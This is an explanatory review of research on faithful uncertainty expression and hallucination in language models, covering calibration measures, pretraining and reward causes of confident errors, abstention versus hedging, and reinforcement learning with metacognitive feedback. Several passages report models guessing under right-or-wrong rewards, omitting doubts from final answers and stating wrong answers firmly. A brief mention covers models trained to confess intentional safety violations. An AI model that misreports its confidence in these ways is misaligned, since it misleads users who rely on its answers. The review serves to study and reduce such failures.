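# Faithful uncertainty expression in language models and reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

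## What does it mean for a model to express uncertainty faithfully?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many people use these models to look up facts, but the replies tend to sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. A model expresses uncertainty faithfully when the wording of its answer shows how strongly it favours that answer over the alternatives. This differs from the more familiar requirement that a model's confidence should match its accuracy.

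*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a test set that includes the question "Who was the screenwriter for *The Dress*?" Under a plain instruction, the reply named Harold Pinter, without qualification. Under a prompt that encouraged hedging, the reply was that it was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. Models choose each next word partly at random, so the replies could also differ if someone asked one model the question 20 times, starting afresh each time. For example, 11 replies might name van Warmerdam, 6 Pinter and 3 other people.

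Those counts give an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, which is how strongly it favours an answer: 0.55 for van Warmerdam and 0.30 for Pinter. Counting agreement among samples is the usual way to estimate this, but not the only one. Expressed confidence is what a single reply conveys to its reader, either as a number or in words. "The screenwriter was Harold Pinter" conveys near certainty, while "it might have been Harold Pinter" conveys much less. Researchers call the confidence a sentence conveys its decisiveness and score it from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would give to the claim from its wording alone.

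The varying answers in the example are invented, but real cases can be worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A reader who saw only one reply would have had no sign that the next would contradict it.

### Four cases, and a fifth thing they leave out

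A model expresses uncertainty faithfully when it words an answer firmly if it is sure of it and hedges if it is unsure.

| | Firm wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure (19 of 20 samples agree) | Faithful | Unfaithful: an unnecessary hedge |
| Unsure (6 of 20 samples agree) | Unfaithful: a missing hedge | Faithful |

This table does not consider whether the answers are true. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 19 times in 20 and adds "I am sure". Its intrinsic confidence is 0.95 and its wording conveys about the same confidence, so the answer is faithful even though it is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. On their reading, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer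 if asked again.

Faithfulness in this sense guarantees less than the word suggests in ordinary speech. Somebody who reads "I am sure" takes it as information about Australia, not about how often a model repeats its answer. Decisiveness is itself defined by how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be *true*. Faithful wording therefore helps the reader only to the extent that repeated answers are true, and there is evidence that they often are. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, meaning models fresh from their first stage of training, are "remarkably calibrated" in the meaning of the answers they generate. Answers that such a model repeats in 80% of samples are right roughly 80% of the time. But this is a regularity over many questions, and a model can still consistently give wrong answers to individual ones, such as naming Sydney as the capital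 of Australia.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced faithful expression as a separate, measurable goal and gave two reasons for aiming at it rather than directly at truth. The first is feasibility. To hedge in line with the facts, a model must be able to tell which of its own statements are false, and models do this worst on the questions where a warning would matter most. A model's intrinsic uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so in principle it is always available. The second is honesty. In their thought experiment, a model learns from conspiracy channels and comes to favour some falsehood very strongly. A hedge that matched the facts ("I think so, but I'm really not sure") would misreport the model's confidence.

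The feasibility argument is the stronger of the two. In the conspiracy case, most readers would prefer a hedge, even an insincere one, so the example also shows that honesty about the model can conflict with usefulness to the reader. Earlier work put usefulness first. Yona and colleagues cite studies from 2022 that trained models to state a confidence, or adjusted a chatbot's phrasing, according to how likely the answer was to be correct.

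### What counts as a hallucination

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, but the meaning of the word has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any content that the source document did not support, even if the content was true. As people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover fluent but false statements about the world.

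Some researchers now want to narrow the term "hallucination" again. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors, so a wrong answer with an explicit "I'm not sure" does not count. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it this way. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. Yona, Geva and Matias also use the narrow definition.

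The broad and narrow senses of "hallucination" give different counts. If a model gets 30 questions out of 100 wrong and hedges 20 of those answers, it has hallucinated 30 times in the broad sense but only 10 times in the narrow one, which excludes hedged errors. A developer could therefore cut the narrow count to zero without correcting any of the model's errors. Below, "hallucination" has the broad sense of a false statement generated by a model, except where noted that a source uses the narrow one.

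In the narrow definition, Kim and colleagues judge confidence by wording alone, so a response is confident if it contains no explicit expression of uncertainty. An unhedged "Harold Pinter" at an intrinsic confidence of 0.30 and an unhedged "Sydney" at 0.95 therefore both count as hallucinations. Faithful hedging, however, would qualify the Pinter answer and leave the Sydney answer unchanged.

### Calibration and discrimination

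Factual calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if the forecasts average a 60% chance of rain and it rains on 60% of days. A study may use either expressed or intrinsic confidence, and the choice matters. Faithful calibration is agreement between expressed and intrinsic confidence, and checking it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

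Discrimination is a separate property from calibration: it measures how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues uses a simple example to show that a model can be calibrated without discriminating well. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reader decide which answers to check.

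Three measures recur in this literature.

- Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that lower is better.
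- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Under the Brier score, a model that states 90% confidence receives a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if its answer is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that states 60% receives a penalty of 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong, so its lower confidence increases the penalty for a right answer but reduces it for a wrong one.

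Fleming and Lau also give an example that is the opposite of the model with a constant 60%. A person taking a general-knowledge test gets 60% of the answers right, and rates every correct answer as 90% likely to be correct and every error as 80% likely. The table gives all three measures for both cases and for a model that combines some of the strengths of each. In every case, 60 of 100 answers are right.

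| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on every right answer, 80% on every wrong one | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The Brier scores in the top two rows are almost equal, although one set of confidence scores is useless for picking out errors and the other picks them out perfectly. Fleming and Lau describe how the Brier score breaks down into the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels). The outcome variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. For the constant 60%, the other two terms are zero. For the test-taker, they nearly cancel, because overconfidence adds 0.26 and telling right answers from wrong ones subtracts 0.24.

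A constant score is the more serious failure. Anyone who noticed the test-taker's habit could read "90%" as "right" and "80%" as "wrong" and know exactly which answers were correct, but a constant score gives no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Actual models fall in between. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and that its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

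The model with the constant 60% can also be unfaithful. If its samples agree 20 times in 20 on one question and 5 times in 20 on another, a stated 60% understates its confidence on the first and overstates it on the second, even if 60% matches its average accuracy over all questions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues warn that a model may look factually calibrated and still misreport its internal confidence. Studies therefore need to score faithfulness and factual calibration separately. *MetaFaith* (2025), which tests prompts meant to produce honest hedges, uses one set of measures to compare wording with intrinsic confidence, and uses expected calibration error and the Brier score to compare intrinsic confidence with accuracy.

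Perfectly faithful wording conveys the model's intrinsic confidence unchanged, so it separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as that confidence does.

### Metacognition

Psychologists studied the same problem in people long before language models. Fleming and Lau describe metacognition as the ability to recognise one's own successful cognitive processing, for instance in a memory task. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". Steyvers and Peters define metacognition more widely, to include regulating one's own thinking as well as assessing it. The distinction between monitoring and control goes back to Nelson and Narens in 1990. *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)*, a paper on memory complaints and related conditions, summarises their model as a "meta-level" that monitors ordinary thinking and adjusts it. For example, a student is monitoring when they sense that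 they haven't absorbed a chapter, and exercising control when they reread it.

For a language model, monitoring would mean estimating how reliable an answer is, and control would mean acting on that estimate by, for example, hedging, declining to answer or running a search. The parallel with human metacognition has some substance, since Steyvers and Peters point to a theory that human certainty arises from the consistency of the candidate answers that come to mind, which is close to counting how many of 20 sampled answers agree.

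But counting 11 matching answers out of 20 measures the model from outside, and the model may not have access to that figure while it generates a single reply. People's confidence judgments seem to rest on a separate evaluation of their own thinking. Steyvers and Peters note that language models may not form such an evaluation unless a prompt calls for it. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition of metacognition for language models, and observe that many papers use the term for little more than having a model review and revise its output. A claim that a method improves metacognition therefore means little unless readers know which judgment the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

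### How training enters

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Two post-training techniques are relevant here.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with the replies they want, which makes those replies more probable. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses this to teach hedging, in a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). FUT samples answers from a model, adds hedges that match how often the samples agree, and trains the model on the hedged answers. It is meant to change how the model words its answers without changing which answers it favours.

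In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used version that samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In its simplest form, a reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four replies earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training reinforces replies with larger advantages more strongly and makes replies with negative advantages less likely.

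Developers choose what the reward measures, and they can include how well the model's stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which Liu and colleagues at Yale University and Google Research introduced in 2026, starts from such a reward and also has the model predict how faithful its stated confidence was. Among replies with above-average faithfulness, RLMF increases the advantage most for those where that prediction was accurate.

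## Why do models state wrong answers with confidence?

A confident wrong answer is a false statement given without any warning that it might be wrong. Different stages of a model's training contribute to the error and to the missing warning, so explaining why a model makes errors may not explain why it sounds confident.

### Rare facts in pretraining

A model can work out some facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, from a general rule. A stranger's birthday follows no rule, so a model can know it only if its training text contained it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that well-calibrated base models produce falsehoods about such arbitrary facts at some minimum rate, even if the training text contains no errors.

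The proof draws on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training collection are about people whose birthday appears there only once. In new text from the same source, roughly 20% of birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays never appear in the collection. Pretraining pushes a model to generate statements in the same proportions as its source, so about 20% of the birthdays it gives will also be for people whose birthdays were not in the collection. The model has to guess these dates, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

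The unavoidable errors concern birthdays that never appeared in the training data. A model may correctly reproduce the birthdays that appeared once, which serve only to estimate the rate of those errors.

Kalai and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In their setting, with at least 99% probability, a base model satisfies:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

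Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, w is 364, so if s is 0.20 and N is a billion, the error rate is at least about 0.19 − δ. The bound is useless with only 10,000 examples, because the third term alone is 0.90, and for yes-or-no questions, because w is 1. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s, so rare facts alone do not force a rate much higher than s.

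In this proof, calibration is measured on the group of answers to which a model gives more than a certain probability. The miscalibration δ is the gap between how often the model generates answers from this group and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to shrink the gap, because a model that generated these answers too often could predict the text better by scaling their probabilities down. Calibration in this sense is different from factual calibration.

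Both proofs assume that the training examples are independent draws from a fixed, error-free source. Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and, in the simplest version, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real text breaks these assumptions, although Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training data to make the problem worse. *Innovation* (2026), which restates the 2023 framework, notes that the framework does not define truth independently of the source. A "fact" is anything the source might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it generated a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and Vempala describe this as a simplification they could drop without changing the results.

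The proofs give no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Most published articles appear many times because CVs, indexes and other papers list them, so invented references need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity. The proofs also don't cover facts that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these errors to a poor model. For example, in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

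They also do not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be badly calibrated in the sense of the proof, because its output would not resemble ordinary text.

Experimental support for the theory comes mainly from simulations. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved hallucination. Testing the theory on commercial models is much harder because people can word the same fact in many ways, and Kalai and Vempala warn that measuring their kind of calibration may be intractable.

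Even if fully confirmed, this account would explain only the errors, not the confident wording. A model that guesses among 365 dates will usually give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, so its intrinsic confidence is low. The confident wording probably comes from imitating human text. People who write down a birthday usually know it, and a model that imitates them will say "I don't know" about as often as they do, regardless of what it knows.

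### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could correct this by teaching models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage such admissions. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing gives a higher average score even when the chance is only 1%.

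Ranking models by their number of correct answers can favor the one that makes more false statements. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If one admits that it doesn't know those 40, it scores 60 and makes no false statements, while the other guesses every time and averages a score of 64, with 36 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They took most of the ten from two public leaderboards and added SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual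 errors, and 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user. A grader might well judge "I don't know" unhelpful and score it below a reply with errors.

The survey's ten prominent benchmarks are not a representative sample, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection, HELM, in which some tests accept "I don't know" as an answer. But the survey covers the scores that developers were advertising at the time, which are the most likely to influence how they build models. A test that subtracted points for wrong answers would remove the incentive to guess when the guess is unlikely to be right.

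The arithmetic of guessing is certain, but its influence on models is less certain. A benchmark affects a model only through the decisions of the model's developers, and Kalai and colleagues argue for that influence without testing it. The connection is much more direct when developers use the same scoring rule as a training reward. According to *RL-ARC* (2026), the standard reward in training for reasoning is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper proposes a reward that also takes account of stated confidence.

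Under GRPO, a model that samples four replies to a hard question might produce a lucky correct guess, two wrong guesses and an "I don't know". This reward gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the advantage is +0.75 for the lucky guess and −0.25 for each of the others, and training discourages the honest reply as much as the wrong ones. "I don't know" can never have a positive advantage, because 0 is the lowest possible reward.

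Right-or-wrong scoring explains guessing better than it explains firm wording. If a grader checks only the date, "probably 30 September" gets the same score as "30 September", so the reward neither penalises nor encourages the word "probably". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts right-or-wrong scoring among the root causes of the gap between confidence and correctness, and says that binary rewards make calibration worse. Researchers can test the second claim by comparing models before and after training.

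### What post-training changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made an early comparison of this kind. It used multiple-choice questions, on which a model's confidence is the probability it gives to A, B, C or D. The pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated, but it was noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one model, now several generations old, and did not test stated confidence. It does show that post-training can change a model's underlying probabilities as well as the wording of its answers.

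Evidence on preference training, which teaches a model to favour the replies that people or other models rate more highly, is less clear. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) examines two open models trained with a common form of it, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finds them worse calibrated than versions corrected in three different ways. These comparisons do not show how much of the miscalibration was caused by preference training.

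Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated the stages in *AbstentionBench*. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some that lacked essential details. For example, nobody can calculate a drug dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight. They counted a reply as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

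Kirichenko and colleagues compared stages of post-training using Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context, where supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered abstention. We would expect this drop from the grading argument, although Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesize that the reward caused it.

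They also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B abstained 24% less on average. These versions did worse even on mathematics and science questions, which their training had targeted, and often invented the missing information. When the Qwen-based model could reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one mathematics dataset and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The Llama and Qwen reasoning models learned largely by imitating written-out reasoning, so Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

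The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it was not. In these cases the failure is one of expression, because the model has relevant information but does not report it.

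These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, but work from 2026 describes the same problem in newer training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. They trace part of the problem to a mathematical conflict, in which the parameter changes that most increase accuracy can work against those that reduce calibration error. By training the two objectives separately, they matched GRPO's accuracy with much less overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) still treats overconfidence in models' stated confidence as a problem, and tests a remedy on 16 benchmarks.

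Preference training can raise abstention in Tülu 3, which is consistent with GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning, because a model can decline to answer more often and still become less well calibrated. The case against right-or-wrong rewards is stronger than the case against preference training, since the incentive is explicit and both the Tülu 3 comparison and the 2026 work support it.

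### Familiar names and missing answers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should have declined. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. They then altered the features in the model itself to see whether its replies changed as expected.

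When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays without the usual chat format, Haiku continued the sentence as a base model would and named pickleball. In its role as an assistant, it replied that it had no definitive record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and that become more active when a name is unfamiliar. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball".

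The interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

A mechanism like this can fail when a name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them led the model to decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name was enough to suppress the default refusal.

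The evidence is causal but incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to produce these effects, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases all come from those successes and from a single model. Still, the Batkin example complicates the claim that post-training removes honesty, because fine-tuning had added a tendency to decline that the base model lacked.

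### Errors despite knowledge

Some errors occur even though the model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia and search questions that a model got right in its most probable answer and in five random samples. They then put the questions in two other settings. In one, the user wrote like a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, a student answering test questions needed only to pass. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word).

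They set a threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of these errors lay above it. For the base model Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors had a probability above the threshold of 0.5. For the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more, which adds to the evidence that post-training can inflate confidence. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed similar patterns, and Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9B model.

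For the base Llama model on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so the confident errors were not just noise. Simhi and colleagues also tried to filter out errors by measuring how much repeated answers varied, but this missed more of them than the other two methods they tried. Estimates of intrinsic confidence based on agreement among samples may have the same weakness.

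The percentages apply only to errors on questions the model could answer, in settings the researchers chose to provoke such errors, so they do not describe ordinary use. The Bob prompt, for example, contains deliberate spelling mistakes and a statement that guessing is better than not answering. The experiment does show that certainty can depend on the setting of a question, since a model may repeat a right answer in one setting and a wrong answer in another. Asking the question again in the same words might not reveal this, but rephrasing it could.

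### Which errors could a hedge flag?

Expressing uncertainty better can help with wrong answers that a model is unsure of. When a model guesses an unknown birthday, for example, repeated samples would scatter over many dates. In other cases, a model's reasoning contains doubts that its final answer leaves out. Faithful wording would pass these signs of uncertainty on to the reader.

It cannot help with errors that a model is sure of, such as the confident mistakes that Simhi and colleagues provoked. Nor can it help when a model has absorbed a common misconception from its training text and repeats it almost every time, as in the Sydney example. Kalai and colleagues attribute these copied errors to a different cause than errors about rare facts, and note that post-training reduces some of them.

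Training can also turn an uncertain error into a confident one. Suppose a base model gives a particular wrong answer in 6 of 20 samples, so a faithful reply would hedge. If post-training raises that to 19 of 20 without adding any knowledge, a faithful reply would state the same wrong answer firmly.

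## Why teach a model to hedge and not only to abstain?

A model that is unsure of an answer can withhold it (abstain) or give it with a hedge. Abstaining prevents an error if the answer was wrong, but deprives the reader of a correct answer if it was right. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that models cannot separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to withhold only the wrong ones. They conclude that models should give uncertain answers with a hedge.

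### Knowing more and knowing the limits

A model can make fewer factual errors by learning more facts or by getting better at recognising its knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer reliably and what it cannot. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on short factual questions has come from learning more facts.

Results from 2025 fit this claim. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, without access to search, on 1,000 questions about obscure facts. GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 34.4% correctly and declined 3.0%. The newer GPT-5 answered 50.9% correctly but declined only 5.4%, and it got the other 437 questions wrong. If GPT-5 had recognised its knowledge boundary perfectly, it would have declined those 437 too.

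These counts do not show whether GPT-5 failed to detect the limits of its knowledge or detected them and guessed anyway, which right-or-wrong grading encourages. To find out, researchers have to measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how the model acts on that confidence.

### How much abstention costs

The usual measure of this separation is AUROC (0.5 is chance). Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, using a score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Savage and colleagues (2025) reported at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues (2025) reported 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies.

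Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can do worse on other tasks. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which the model must pick the piece a person describes. The models' uncertainty separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66.

To show what such values mean for abstention, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores from two heavily overlapping distributions, one leaning high for right answers and one leaning low for wrong answers. They then rescaled the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining difficulty came from poor discrimination. They withheld every answer below a confidence threshold, which they raised until the wrong answers still given fell from 25% of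 all questions to 5%.

When the simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.71, reaching the target meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share discarded was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95. The table converts these results into counts for 100 questions.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
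| No abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| AUROC 0.95 | about 71 | 5 | about 24 |

The 5% error target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model gives 41 answers and 5 of them are wrong, so each answer it gives still has a 12% chance of being wrong. If the target were 5% of the answers given, the model could give only about 2 of the 75 right answers under the same two distributions.

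With the same distributions, the less ambitious target of halving the number of errors removes only about 20% of the right answers. Results from real models also suggest that a model can abstain on some questions and lose few right answers. On the questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% correctly and GPT-5 about 56%. But GPT-5 declined to answer more often and was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3.

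Two smaller OpenAI models in the results of Haas and colleagues differ more sharply. Per 1,000 questions, o4-mini got 230 right and 735 wrong, while GPT-5 Mini declined 596 and got 173 right and 231 wrong. GPT-5 Mini made 69% fewer errors and gave 25% fewer right answers. In the simulation, the same cut in errors would remove about 39% of the right answers. The comparison is rough because the models have different knowledge, but it suggests that the simulation may overstate how many right answers are lost on very hard questions. It does not challenge the main point, since even GPT-5 Mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted.

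### Could better probes find the truth?

Abstention would withhold few correct answers if researchers could raise AUROC to 0.95. Some think this is possible because models may encode whether a statement is true even when their answers don't reflect it. On this view, the problem lies in the methods for reading that information. A common method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

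Yona and colleagues doubt that one representation of truth covers every rare fact. They point out that probes often fail on kinds of questions they were not trained on, and that models make some errors with high internal certainty. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess their errors. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that training cannot make a model report errors that it does not represent internally.

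This evidence shows that current probes and training methods fall short, but a better method might still succeed. Abstention also requires less of a probe than the reply implies. No probe could recover a birthday that the model never encountered, but a probe would only need to detect that the model is guessing. Misconceptions that a model absorbed from its training text are harder to detect, because the model's internal activity may look the same as it does for a well-known fact.

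In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yona and colleagues consider the search for truth encoded in models worthwhile, but argue that models already have confidence signals that could guide hedges. Better probes would let models withhold fewer correct answers when they abstain, and could also help hedges more closely match the chance that an answer is right.

### What a hedge preserves

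Suppose a well-calibrated model has 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, so 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Its confidence is the same for all of them, so it can't be used to tell which are wrong. If the model withholds them all, the reader avoids the 40 errors but loses the 60 right answers. If it states them all firmly, the reader gets the right answers, but the errors sound just as certain. If it adds "probably" to each, the reader still gets the right answers and is warned that many of the 100 will be wrong.

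The value of that warning depends on how much harm a mistake does. One reader might gain 1 point by acting on a right answer and lose half a point by acting on a wrong one. Acting on all 100 answers would then gain this reader 60 − 20 = 40 points, which they would miss if the model abstained. Another reader, perhaps one looking up drug doses, might lose 3 points by acting on a wrong answer. Acting on all 100 answers would then lose this reader 120 − 60 = 60 points, so they should check the answers or ignore them.

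A developer who relies on abstention must choose one threshold for both readers, while a hedge lets each reader decide whether to use the answer. In principle, a reader who understands the hedge can ignore the answer and be no worse off than if the model had abstained.

The example assumes that the model's confidence matches both its wording and its accuracy. If only 30 of the 100 answers were right, "probably" would still faithfully express the model's 60% confidence, but the first reader would lose 5 points by acting on the answers.

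When a model expresses uncertainty, the 40 wrong answers remain and the reader must now deal with them, but the reader has a reason to treat them with caution. Yona and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they write that the trade-off between trust and usefulness "dissolves" once models express uncertainty.

### Does the new definition only relabel errors?

The 40 hedged errors in the example would not count as hallucinations under the narrow definition that Yona and colleagues use. A measure based on that definition can therefore distinguish a model that hedges its errors from one that does not. But the grader that Haas and colleagues use marks "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" as incorrect, just as it would an unhedged error.

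Yona and colleagues ask for hedges that follow the model's intrinsic confidence, because hedging every answer gives the reader no information about any particular one. This is their response to the objection that teaching a model to hedge only relabels its errors, since it could avoid hallucinating by hedging everything.

The charge still holds if researchers report only the number of confident errors. It is much weaker if they also report the total number of errors and how many right answers the model hedged. In the example, readers would then see that the model still made 40 errors, all hedged, and that it also hedged 60 right answers.

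The definition also assumes that a hedged error does less harm than a firm one, which depends on how people respond to hedges.

### How readers respond

People may prefer firm answers, which could be one reason preference training makes models decisive. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, not creative work, and that a model can hedge only the doubtful part of a long answer, such as a date or a line of code.

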